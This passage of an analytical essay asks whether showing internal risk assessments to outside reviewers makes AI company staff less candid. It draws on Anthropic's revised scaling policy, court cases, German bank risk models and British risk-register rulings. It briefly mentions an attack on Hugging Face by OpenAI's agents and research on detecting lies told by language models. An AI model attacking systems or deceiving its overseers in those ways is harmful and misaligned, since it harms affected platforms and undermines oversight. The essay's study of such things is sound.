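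To address worries about confidentiality, they propose restricting who sees what. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share even that way. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to probe their systems. They also propose giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, which might reassure an engineer who fears that a stranger will misread a tentative sentence. These measures should keep *p* low for leaks and competitors, but they would protect less against a plaintiff, who can ask a court to order the company itself to hand over the engineer's notes.

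Some experimental evidence supports the emphasis on access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a dishonest developer. When asked for a model's response to one input, the developer sometimes supplied its response to a different one. The auditor, another small neural network, had to tell the real answers from the substitutes. Goyal and colleagues varied how far the auditor could see into each model, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had, and found that seeing into the model was decisive.

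How much more access helped depended on the task. For detecting lies told by four large language models, only the first hidden layer that Goyal and colleagues opened to the auditor was crucial. Extra data and computing capacity mattered more than access when the auditor had to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently. In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer and could score the auditor against it. Comparing a risk report with thousands of chat messages is a vaguer task, and the experiments give no value of *q* for it.

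In practice, outside reviewers have sometimes had very little access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An employee who had understated something outside those seven questions would have had little to fear from the researchers.

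### Two predictions that failed to persuade the Supreme Court

Auditors and tenure committees need accurate documents to do their work. Writing less candidly makes a document less useful to the people who asked for it, so showing it to one more reader may affect candour less than opponents of disclosure predict. Two US Supreme Court cases depended partly on this question, and in both the Court rejected the argument that disclosure would reduce candour.

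The first case arose from a tax investigation of the oil company Amerada Hess. During a routine audit, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and began a criminal inquiry. It demanded the files of Arthur Young, the accounting firm that audited the company. These included workpapers in which the auditors listed doubtful positions on the company's tax returns, worked through worst cases, and estimated how likely each position was to cost the company more tax. Few documents in American case law so closely resemble an internal risk assessment. An appeals court protected the workpapers because it feared that companies would otherwise withhold information from their auditors.

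In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a privilege that would have kept auditors' tax workpapers from the IRS. The justices relied on the auditor's power to refuse a clean opinion. An auditor has a professional duty to check the company's tax reserve independently. If managers withhold what he needs, he must qualify his opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one, and investors will notice. The justices concluded that "responsible corporate management" would not run that risk to protect questionable positions on an old tax return. They added that secrecy might damage the audit, since investors would stop trusting an auditor they saw as the company's advocate.

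The justices cited professional standards for the different opinions an auditor can give and the grounds for each. They cited nothing on how managers behave when they know that tax inspectors may read the auditor's papers, so their central claim about candour was a plausible supposition. They also considered only whether companies would hide things from auditors, not whether auditors would write blander workpapers.

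Two features of the case limit what AI companies can learn from it. The IRS had by then restricted its own examiners, who could request such workpapers only in unusual circumstances and with a senior official's written approval, and who were supposed to seek the information from the company first. Arthur Young's client also needed an auditor's opinion to comply with American securities law, whereas an AI company can usually go without an outside evaluation if it thinks the evaluator asks for too much information.

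The U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990) dealt more directly with how people write. In 1985 the university denied tenure to associate professor Rosalie Tung, who alleged discrimination by race, sex and national origin. The Commission demanded her file and those of five men who she said had been treated better. The university withheld its evaluators' confidential letters and the records of committee discussions. It predicted that disclosure would have a "chilling effect" in which evaluators would write less candidly, committees could no longer rely on their letters, and weaker scholars would get tenure.

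The justices again ruled unanimously for disclosure, mainly because Congress had given the Commission access to any relevant evidence and had made no exception for universities. They also thought any proof of discrimination was likely to be in these files. The university had offered a letter giving its committee's reasons, but the Commission could not tell from it whether those reasons were a pretext. The detection argument applies here too, since an investigator who reads only the official explanation has nothing to check it against.

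The justices called the predicted harm to candour speculative. They observed that not every peer review system is confidential, and cited an unpublished doctoral dissertation. They also noted that some letters would reach investigators even under the rule the university wanted, so evaluators could never have counted on secrecy. They accepted that some evaluators might become less candid, but thought others would support their judgements with specific examples to guard against charges of bias.

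The dissertation was the only empirical work the justices cited on this point, and they used it to show that open systems exist, not that people write equally frank letters in them. The rest of their argument was a guess about how academics behave. Sixteen years earlier, in a case about President Nixon's tapes, the same court had guessed the opposite, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The justices quoted that passage in 1990 and set it aside because the Constitution gives presidential communications a protection that peer reviews lack, without claiming that publicity affects professors' candor less than that of presidential advisers.

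Still, their remark about specific examples suggests a possible benefit that is missing from the chilling argument. An engineer who expects a challenge might replace "the filter seems weak" with "the filter let through 14 of the 200 test requests it should have blocked". The second version is easier to check and more useful to whoever has to repair the filter. But if she only has a hunch about a filter that nobody has tested, she has no examples to offer and may keep the hunch to herself.

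### If staff write less down

The detection argument works only if there is a record to search. Staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages can put less in them, and some industries have trained people to do so. Akselrad and Proctor mention "caution in writing" seminars organised by tobacco industry lawyers, and they coin the word "eavescasting" for memos written with a future lawsuit in mind. Between 1975 and 1988, the industry also ran sixteen training conferences, called the College of Tobacco Knowledge, for its spokespeople and allies. At the sixteenth, the organiser told the graduating class that what they had said and heard there should stay there.

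These companies feared plaintiffs and campaigners, not auditors bound to secrecy, so their conduct shows what people do when *p* and *C* are both very high. Companies still wrote things down despite their caution. One archive at the University of California, San Francisco, holds some 150 million pages of documents from tobacco and other industries, though no archive can show how many warnings people decided not to write.

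Reviewers can respond by treating a missing record as a failing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Textron Inc. v. United States Opposition*, a brief in a dispute over a company's tax papers, says that financial auditors require a company to document its tax reserve even when the company sees no possibility of a successful IRS challenge, because it has to show that a reserve of zero is adequate. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse to accept a risk rating of "very low" without the tests and reasoning behind it. However, the government wrote the brief as a party to the dispute, and its description covers only whether the documents must exist, a requirement that a team could meet with a long and bland file.

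A reviewer can also use test outputs and system logs, which are recorded automatically, and an evaluator with access to the model can rerun a test. An engineer who leaves details out of her notes cannot remove them from the logs as easily, although logs can be missing too, as they were on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Interviews, which Brundage and colleagues include in their plan, may bring out some of what people chose not to write down.

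These sources are better at supplying facts than judgements. A reviewer can rerun a test to learn how often a filter fails, but that won't tell her that two engineers disagreed about whether the failures mattered, or that one of them suspected a worse problem elsewhere. If the engineers have got used to discussing such doubts without writing them down, she will hear of them only if she asks the right question and one of them is willing to answer.

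## The view that penalties suppress candour more than readers do

A third view is that people understate risks mainly because a bad result brings a penalty, and that who reads the assessment matters much less. For example, an engineer who rates a risk "medium" to spare her team another month of tests may not be thinking about an outside reviewer.

The earlier calculation put the harm that frankness does to the engineer inside the company at *K* = 15. A formal rule can make that harm much larger. Suppose that a "high" rating now halts the release and *K* rises to 60. With a reviewer in place, she is frank if

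*B* + *q* × *D* > *p* × *C* + *K*

At a 2% chance of hostile use, the right side is 2 + 60 = 62. A reviewer who catches 25% of understatements raises the left side only to 35, and would have to catch more than 52% to make her write frankly. If the company drops the rule and *K* falls to zero, she writes frankly even without a reviewer, because the left side is 10 and the right side is 2.

This view partly restates the fear of exposure, since an engineer has no reason to fear a reader who can do nothing to her. But its predictions differ. Candour should change a good deal if the consequences of a bad rating change while the readers stay the same, and little if only the readers change.

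### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Holden Karnofsky (2026) states this view about AI most clearly, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy published on 24 February 2026. He wrote the post in his own name, not the company's.

Anthropic's older policy listed capability thresholds and the safeguards required once a model reached each one. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to pause. Two thresholds worried Karnofsky. One, CBRN-4, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, AI R&D-5, concerned models that could dramatically speed up AI development. People generally took the policy to mean that once a model reached either threshold, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights (the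 numbers that make up a trained model) against state-backed hackers.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that kind of protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic would therefore have badly damaged itself by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and he thought the public would have gained little. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough.

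Karnofsky was in a position to know, and his testimony is evidence of pressure, but not of distorted assessments. He says he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He had also been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and the pressure was one of his arguments for it.

Such pressure can do the most harm where the evidence could support either answer, because an assessor can then choose the convenient one without writing anything she knows to be false. AI companies may face evidence like this for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

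The same episode also counts against a simple version of the penalty view. The ASL-3 protections took work from many departments and some of the filters annoyed customers, yet Anthropic switched them on without proof that it had to. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making the company's models harder to trick into helping with certain weapons. The difference, in his account, is that the company could meet this requirement. He concludes that a commitment works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable", and that unachievable targets distort priorities and risk assessment.

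Under version 3 of the policy, a risk report doesn't by itself block a release, and the protections that the highest thresholds used to trigger are now mostly recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic must still keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to alert the public and governments. Karnofsky expects that report authors will find it easier to be honest once their conclusions no longer carry such heavy consequences.

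### Reports that trigger nothing

An honest report may also be useless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare thresholds, and on balance they prefer an open admission of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report acknowledging unacceptably high risk but justifying deployment anyway would provoke the same reaction. Anthropic still judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

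Their criticism applies to candour as well as safety, because a company that removes every consequence of a bad rating also removes much of an engineer's reason to give one. The engineer's benefit from a frank rating, *B*, depends on somebody acting on it. If nobody does, *B* may fall to 1, and then even a 2% chance of hostile use, with its expected loss of 2, is enough to keep her quiet.

Karnofsky relies on outside readers to supply the missing pressure, hoping that they will compare different companies' risk reports and that no company will want to publish a poor one. He has some evidence from inside Anthropic, which published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later considered weakening a filter or exempting a customer from it, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. No rule prohibited such changes, but having to explain them discouraged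 staff from adding to the risk.

Readers' disapproval can itself act as a penalty. If it is strong enough to discipline a company, it is strong enough to make the people writing its reports careful about what they admit. Karnofsky, the leading advocate of the penalty view, seems aware of this. He calls external review "high-stakes" because a reviewer who judged the company unreasonable would have great credibility, and the company could hardly argue back in public about confidential details.

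The argument also suits a company that wants fewer constraints. Anyone subject to a rule can say that it tempts them to misreport. Taxpayers could say this of income tax, but governments check tax returns rather than abolish the tax. Anthropic could in principle have kept its commitment to pause and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's main reasons for not doing so have little to do with candour. He thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. If so, the commitment was a bad idea even with perfectly honest assessments. If he is wrong, dropping it removed a real safeguard, and that loss has to be weighed against the gain in honesty.

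One critic who commented under his post complained that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic had told them the security requirements were unachievable, and says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. On this account, the employees' confidence was a failure of assessment, made years before any model came near the thresholds, when a frank answer would have caused the company only some embarrassment.

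An author who no longer has to deny that a model is dangerous may still feel pressure to say that it makes little difference to the overall risk. The old policy had a clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that a company using such a clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little to the risk others already create, even when it adds a lot. Under version 3, Anthropic can still defend a decision partly on those grounds, with the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

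### German banks and the loans they called safe

Banks have worked under the same kind of arrangement for much longer. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on the shareholders first. Until 2007 German banks had to hold a fixed amount of capital for each broad class of loan. Under new international rules, Basel II, a bank could instead estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. It then had to hold more capital for borrowers it thought riskier, so a frank estimate of a risky borrower cost it money.

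*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual way Germany introduced these rules. The supervisor had to approve each of a bank's risk models before the bank could use it to set capital, and approval took years. In the meantime, the bank's own estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans, while the old fixed rule still applied to others. The bank reported estimates for both groups to the supervisor, who needed those for the second group to decide whether to approve the models. The supervisor therefore read both sets of estimates, but only one set determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

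Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's credit register to follow these banks' corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, and compared the estimates with what happened to the borrowers.

| Averages, 2008–2012 | Estimate did not set capital | Estimate set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
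| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks were slightly too pessimistic when their estimates had no effect on capital. They reported less risk when the estimates did affect capital, yet those borrowers defaulted more often. The estimates that affected capital were too low in every year of the study, through a recession and the recovery from it, so an unexpected downturn can't explain the gap.

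The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at the same time, where one bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's didn't. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

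The interest rates are the best evidence of what the banks knew. A bank that believed the second group of borrowers was safer would normally have charged them less, but the banks charged them more. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk and left it out of what they told the supervisor. The researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of the nearly 300,000 yearly loan records. The difference in rates also held for loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank can charge more for reasons other than default risk, so the rates are strong evidence but not proof.

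The understatement was largest where it reduced required capital the most. Under the Basel formula, a small reduction in the estimate for a very safe borrower lowers the capital requirement much more than the same reduction for a risky one. The banks estimated an average default risk of 0.06% for the quarter of loans they rated safest, but 0.53% of those loans defaulted. In the quarter they rated riskiest, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimates. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-funded banks for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

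The banks don't appear to have altered their old estimates, since the figures for existing borrowers showed no significant change when a portfolio moved to the new system. The errors were concentrated in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped feeding unfavourable "soft" information into the models, meaning judgements that a supervisor can't easily check, such as a doubt about a firm's management.

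Part of the gap could have arisen without any bank shading its estimates. Several banks may estimate a firm's risk honestly but with different errors, and the bank with the most optimistic estimate may offer the best terms and win the loan. The register would then fill up with estimates that were too low. Behn and colleagues accept that this could also have happened, but it doesn't easily explain why the banks charged these borrowers more.

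Outside supervisors did not prevent any of this, although they had approved the models, received the estimates and required yearly checks on them. They had hundreds of models to assess, took them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates that contradicted the estimates. Outside readers have the least effect on candour when they see a report without the record that contradicts it. A few firms in the data also had a public credit rating that a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate, and the gap was smaller for those firms. This fits the argument for outside reading, but it rests on about 0.1% of the firms and on calculations that Behn and colleagues mention but do not print.

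### Penalties for understating a risk

The penalties discussed so far fall on authors who report high risks. Regulators can also penalise authors whose risk estimates turn out to be too low, and a study of banks' trading desks suggests that this encourages them to report higher risks.

Large banks report a daily figure for their trading called value-at-risk, which is usually the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's figure is accurate, its losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter. A higher figure means a higher capital requirement, so banks have a reason to report a low figure. But a bank whose losses exceed its figure too often has probably been reporting too little risk, and regulators then raise its capital requirement for later periods.

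Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, which made them look accurate, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, when they reported more risk than they needed to, and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

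Volatile markets can explain some of that rise, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital had fallen by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing in the data), it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. Greater risk-taking alone would not produce this result, because a bank that reports its added risk honestly has a higher value-at-risk, which its losses should still exceed on one day in a hundred. The banks' reported figures also responded less to recent market volatility when they were short of capital, which suggests that they used their freedom in building the models to keep the figures down.

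The regulators' own penalty provides another test. A bank with four or fewer breaches in the past year is in the green zone. A fifth breach moves it into the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank that has just had its fifth already faces much of the penalty. Begley and colleagues found that banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. They assume that the quality of a bank's models doesn't suddenly drop between the fourth breach and the fifth. If that is right, the banks reported more cautiously while they could still avoid the yellow zone.

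In the engineer's terms, a penalty for reporting danger adds to *K* and makes her less frank, while a penalty for understating it adds to *D* and makes her franker. Penalties for understatement often come later. A bank that reports too little risk saves capital today and may be penalised a year later, by which time it may have recovered. That delay makes underreporting attractive to a bank in trouble, and Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. An AI company racing a competitor to a release could reason the same way about a critical review due six months later.

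### Companies that admitted weak controls

In one case from American company law, the penalties fell mostly on people who had been candid. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company and its auditor to state in the annual report whether the company's internal controls over its accounts are effective. A company that finds a serious weakness has to disclose it, so that investors have some warning before any errors in its accounts come to light.

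Sarah Rice, David Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies that reported serious weaknesses in their controls and companies that didn't. Their 2015 study covered 659 companies that had to correct their published accounts between late 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's press release *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Only 134 had reported a serious weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they corrected the accounts that their controls had been weak all along.

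The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse. They were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, 15% to 26% more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year, and 6% to 9% more likely to change auditor. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, though the three researchers considered this evidence weaker. The comparisons controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for how the stock market reacted. The pattern held even among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose.

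The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly say later that they didn't know about it. The engineer who imagined a lawyer reading her report to a jury had the same worry. Companies that kept quiet seem to have faced no extra penalty, even though the law required them to disclose. In the earlier notation, *C* was substantial and *D* was close to zero. Rules in aviation and environmental law try to lower *C* by limiting how the authorities may use a report against the people who made it.

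The study describes who was punished, but it doesn't track whether the same companies disclosed less the next time. An earlier study, *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012), comes closer to that question. It found that only a minority of companies whose misstatements stemmed from weak controls had acknowledged the weakness at the time, and that this share declined over the years. Companies may have learned that candour hurt them, but the share may also have fallen for other reasons, such as less attention from auditors once the scandals had faded.

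Both studies also leave out the companies for which candour may have worked best. A company that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to correct its accounts would not appear among the 659. The penalties in the study therefore apply to candid companies whose accounts went wrong anyway, and the penalties for other candid companies could be much lower.

This case does not clearly show that penalties suppress candour more than readers do. Section 404 does not fine companies for having weak controls. Investors brought the lawsuits, and their anger presumably contributed to the firings, so the penalty existed because outsiders could read the disclosure. Rice and Weber found that companies with a greater need for outside finance were less likely to report their weaknesses, which suggests that they feared how readers would respond.

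### Telling penalties apart from readers

The German study comes nearest to separating the effect of penalties from the effect of outside readers, because the supervisor read both sets of estimates and only the consequences differed. It shows that increasing the penalty for a bad estimate makes estimates less accurate when an outsider reads them. It can't show whether the same penalty would do as much damage without an outside reader, or how much damage a reader does alone, because the supervisor read everything in the comparison and also enforced the capital rule.

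An invented example shows what is missing. Four groups of safety teams each know of ten weak safeguards. A frank report automatically delays the release for two of the groups, and an outside reviewer reads the reports of two. The table shows how many of the weak safeguards each group reports.

| | Report delays nothing | Report delays the release |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues read it | 9 | 6 |
| Colleagues and an outside reviewer read it | 8 | 4 |

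When only colleagues read the report, the prospect of a delay leads teams to list three fewer weaknesses. When the reviewer reads it too, the prospect of a delay leads them to list four fewer, perhaps because they expect the reviewer to insist on the delay. Adding the reviewer lowers the number by one when nothing depends on the report and by two when the release does. Here the penalty reduces candour more than the reader does, as the third view claims. But the German study compares only the two numbers in the bottom row. Knowing that those are 8 and 4 is not enough to work out the top row, which could also be 10 and 10. In that case the delay would do no harm without an outside reader.

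The banks in the German study also had a reason to be accurate in the estimates that did not set capital, because they needed accurate estimates to get the supervisor to approve their remaining models. The study therefore compares estimates that benefited the bank if they were accurate with estimates that benefited it if they were low. An AI company's risk report that triggers no consequences might lack both incentives, and there is no reason to assume that it would be as accurate as the German banks' better estimates.

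The trading study has a different limitation. The number of breaches doesn't show whether a weak bank reported less risk to save capital or to calm its lenders. A bank's readers stayed the same from one quarter to the next while its need for capital changed, which again points to the penalty. But the banks in the study published their figures, so a bank short of capital also had more reason to fear that nervous lenders might withdraw their money. Begley and colleagues mention this motive.

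A cleaner test would cover all four combinations: a penalty, an outside reader, both, or neither. A company could randomly choose which teams' ratings could delay a release and, separately, which teams' ratings an outsider would read. It would then give every team the same test results and ask each for a rating. The teams would have to believe that the consequences were real. The organisers would also need to know the right answer, for instance by planting faults in a system before the teams examined it.

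That last requirement is harder to meet for AI than for banks. Behn and colleagues could tell that an estimate of 0.06% was too low because they could count the defaults among tens of thousands of such loans. Nobody can check a rating of "very low" for a catastrophe this way, because a frank author and a dishonest one would both have predicted a year without one. Planted faults would test whether teams report the weaknesses they find, but not whether they are candid about how much those weaknesses matter.

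Two of Anthropic's risk ratings rose in August 2026, as the penalty view would predict, but the company's change of policy is not a clean test of that view either. The policy that dropped the commitment to pause also introduced the risk reports and moved the company towards outside review, so the penalty and the readers changed at the same time.

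## What happened when British government risk registers were ordered released

The supervisor in the German study read the banks' estimates throughout, so the study could not show how people react to a new reader. British freedom-of-information cases come closer to showing this. In each case, someone outside a public body asked to see an internal document. The body refused, arguing that officials would write the next one less frankly, and a tribunal decided whether to release it. Several of these documents were risk registers, which list a project's risks, their ratings and the planned responses.

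### The legal test

The Freedom of Information Act 2000, whose disclosure rules took effect in January 2005, lets anyone ask a public authority for information it holds. A department that wants to keep a risk register private usually relies on one of two exemptions. Section 35 covers the making of government policy. Section 36 applies if a minister or other "qualified person" reasonably believes that disclosure would be likely to inhibit frank advice and discussion, or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. This condition is easy to meet because the First-tier Tribunal (2014) read "likely" as a realistic possibility, which can be well below 50%.

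Both exemptions are qualified, which means the department must still release the document unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. When a requester complains, the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, weighs the two. Either side can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge sits with two other members, and from there to the Upper Tribunal on points of law.

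Departments make two arguments that releasing a register would be harmful. The safe-space argument is that officials still working on a decision need to consider their options without having to defend each one in the press. This argument weakens once ministers have decided. The chilling-effect argument is that officials who see one candid document reach the newspapers will write later ones less candidly. A tribunal can accept the safe-space argument and let a department withhold a register without accepting the chilling-effect argument.

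In 2015 an Upper Tribunal judge, Mr Justice Charles, pointed out a weakness in the chilling-effect argument, in a passage that the First-tier Tribunal (2016) later quoted. Because the exemptions are qualified, no official can count on secrecy, and a well-informed official knows that a document is more likely to be released the more the public needs to see it. Charles expected any department making the argument to address this point and to explain why officials would neglect their duty to give frank advice. The US Supreme Court had said something similar about tenure letters in 1990. But officials who have always known that a document might be released may have been writing guardedly from the start.

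### Two registers on the NHS

In 2010 the government announced a far-reaching and controversial reorganisation of the National Health Service. That November, John Healey, the opposition's health spokesman, asked for the "transition" risk register, which mostly covered the practical risks of carrying out the plans. In February 2011 Nicholas Cecil asked for the "strategic" register, which concerned policy decisions that ministers might still have to make. The Department of Health refused both requests. The Commissioner ordered the department to release both, and it appealed.

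The barrister Robin Hopkins, who later represented the Commissioner in a similar case, summarised the tribunal's 2012 decision in Panopticon's *Chilling effect, safe space and the NHS risk registers*. Lord O'Donnell, recently retired as head of the civil service, gave evidence for the department. He called risk registers the most important tool across government for managing risk when advising ministers, and addressed the danger of a chilling effect. Healey answered that in ten years as a minister he had never been shown one. Another of the department's witnesses said the registers gave officials a safe space to "think the unthinkable". The tribunal found this hard to reconcile with the registers, particularly the transition register, which identified the sorts of risks one would expect a competent department to identify.

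This finding made disclosure look harmless, but it tells us little about candour, because the authors might already have left out anything startling.

The tribunal found no actual evidence that officials had become less frank after comparable releases, such as that of a 2008 risk register on a third runway at Heathrow. It also had a 2010 report by the Constitution Unit at University College London, which had found little evidence of a chilling effect. The tribunal thought the department was in effect asking for an absolute exemption for risk registers at that stage of a policy, which Parliament had not provided.

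The tribunal still found the case very difficult, and it treated the registers differently because of their content and timing. When Healey made his request, the government had already settled its main policy in a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans, so the need for a safe space had weakened. The public also had strong reasons to want the information, because the reforms were exceptionally large and the Conservatives had promised before the election to end top-down reorganisation of the NHS. The tribunal therefore ordered the department to release the transition register. But when Cecil made his request, Parliament's reaction was forcing ministers to rethink parts of the policy, so the tribunal let the department withhold the strategic register.

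The reforms had become law by the time the tribunal published its full reasons, according to the BBC's *Public interest 'high' in publishing NHS risk register*. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, then vetoed the release of the transition register in May 2012. Officials therefore had no release to react to, so the best-known British case about the chilling effect did not test whether it occurs.

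### Universal Credit and the demand for proof

Universal Credit is a single payment that replaces several working-age benefits and tax credits. In March 2012, Tony Collins, who runs a campaigning website, asked the Department for Work and Pensions for its reviews of the programme. In April, John Slater, a consultant, asked for three of the documents that staff used to manage it. The Upper Tribunal's *Department for Work and Pensions v Information Commissioner & Ors* (2015) describes the four documents in dispute.

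| Document | Contents | Commissioner's decision in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | 100 pages on problems that might happen, with the action taken to prevent them | Withhold |
| Issues register | Seven problems that had already happened | Release |
| Milestone schedule | A one-sheet timeline, with steps marked as complete, at risk or missed | Release |
| Project assessment review | 30 pages of findings by a team from outside the project | Release |

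The department's witness at the first hearing was Sarah Cox, a senior manager on the programme. The department argued that people compiling a register need to practise "creative pessimism", imagining even unlikely failures, and that they would no longer write bluntly and pithily if registers were published. When asked in cross-examination for firm evidence of this, Cox said she relied on her sense, from experience, of how people react.

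The First-tier Tribunal ordered the department to release everything except officials' names. It reasoned that the government had had about ten years to collect evidence of a chilling effect, and that "a simple comparison of documents before and after disclosure" should be easy to make. Cox had not suggested that publishing an earlier report on the programme, the Starting Gate Review, had inhibited anyone. The tribunal added that a responsible official might be more afraid of the public learning that she had hidden a risk than of the public reading her blunt warning. Supporters of showing assessments to outsiders also argue that fear of being caught hiding a risk can keep writers candid.

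Two Upper Tribunal judges disagreed about this reasoning. Nicholas Wikeley refused the department permission to appeal in June 2014. In a ruling quoted in Campaign4Change's *Upper Tribunal refuses DWP leave to appeal ruling on Universal Credit reports* (2014), he took the lower tribunal to mean only that the department had offered no persuasive evidence. Edward Jacobs later allowed the appeal to proceed, and in July 2015 he set aside the lower tribunal's decision.

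Jacobs held that the tribunal had set "an unrealistic and unattainable standard". He thought disclosure might well have made some officials more careful, but he expected them to be subtle about it and unlikely to admit it or leave written evidence. He also rejected the comparison with the Starting Gate Review, which was less detailed than the project assessment review and which the tribunal had never read.

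Jacobs also worried that a journalist could present a long list of precautions against one risk as evidence of a project in trouble, and that ministers would then have to respond. He thought this disruption could itself affect what officials were willing to put on record.

He sent the case back to a new panel, which was not allowed to count the missing comparison against the department. He suggested that a more realistic tribunal might have relied more on "probability and human nature", but he did not find that a chilling effect existed.

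Jacobs was right that officials seldom record why they soften a sentence. But if softening leaves no trace, a tribunal would see the same evidence whether it happened often or never, which makes the department's prediction almost impossible to refute. Jacobs may also have underestimated what the documents could show. Staff updated the Universal Credit risk register almost daily, so many versions must have existed, and a researcher with access could have compared how they described the same risk.

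Panopticon's *Is it Getting Chilly in Here?* (2015) describes a familiar pattern in which public bodies predict that releasing information will be disastrous, the information comes out anyway, and government carries on. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicts that government will stop working, but it doesn't answer Jacobs, because government could also carry on with blander risk registers.

### The rehearing in 2016

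By the rehearing, the department no longer objected to releasing the milestone schedule, which left three documents in dispute. Its new witness, Cath Hamp, had been a senior manager on the programme since November 2012. She adopted Cox's statement, but she thought that junior staff would write less and explain sensitive matters in person. Cox had predicted longer documents, padded with explanations and caveats. Hamp accepted that both of them were relying on an educated guess or hunch. Their disagreement weakened the department's case. It also poses a problem for researchers, who could not measure a chilling effect by the length of a register if some officials wrote less and others wrote more.

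Hamp knew of no change in officials' behaviour after three earlier releases: a review of the plan for identity cards, the registers for a badger cull, and a review of the HS2 railway. This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because she was aware only in general terms that the releases had happened and was poorly placed to notice their effects. But if they had made so little impression on a manager with 30 years in the civil service, they probably had not alarmed many of her colleagues either.

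Her examples of real changes mostly involved leaks. She said that after the Starting Gate Review was leaked to the Daily Telegraph in 2011, officials felt "under siege" and the department imposed security measures that hindered their work. In 2013 someone leaked a report on staff morale, and people became reluctant to share comments that might sound critical of the programme.

The reluctance in 2013 was a chilling effect, if Hamp described it correctly. But it followed a leak, which gives colleagues a reason to distrust one another, whereas a department can plan for a release that a tribunal has ordered. The 2011 example is weaker because Hamp had not yet joined the programme and was repeating what she had heard at her induction. The First-tier Tribunal also refers to the release of that review as voluntary elsewhere in its decision.

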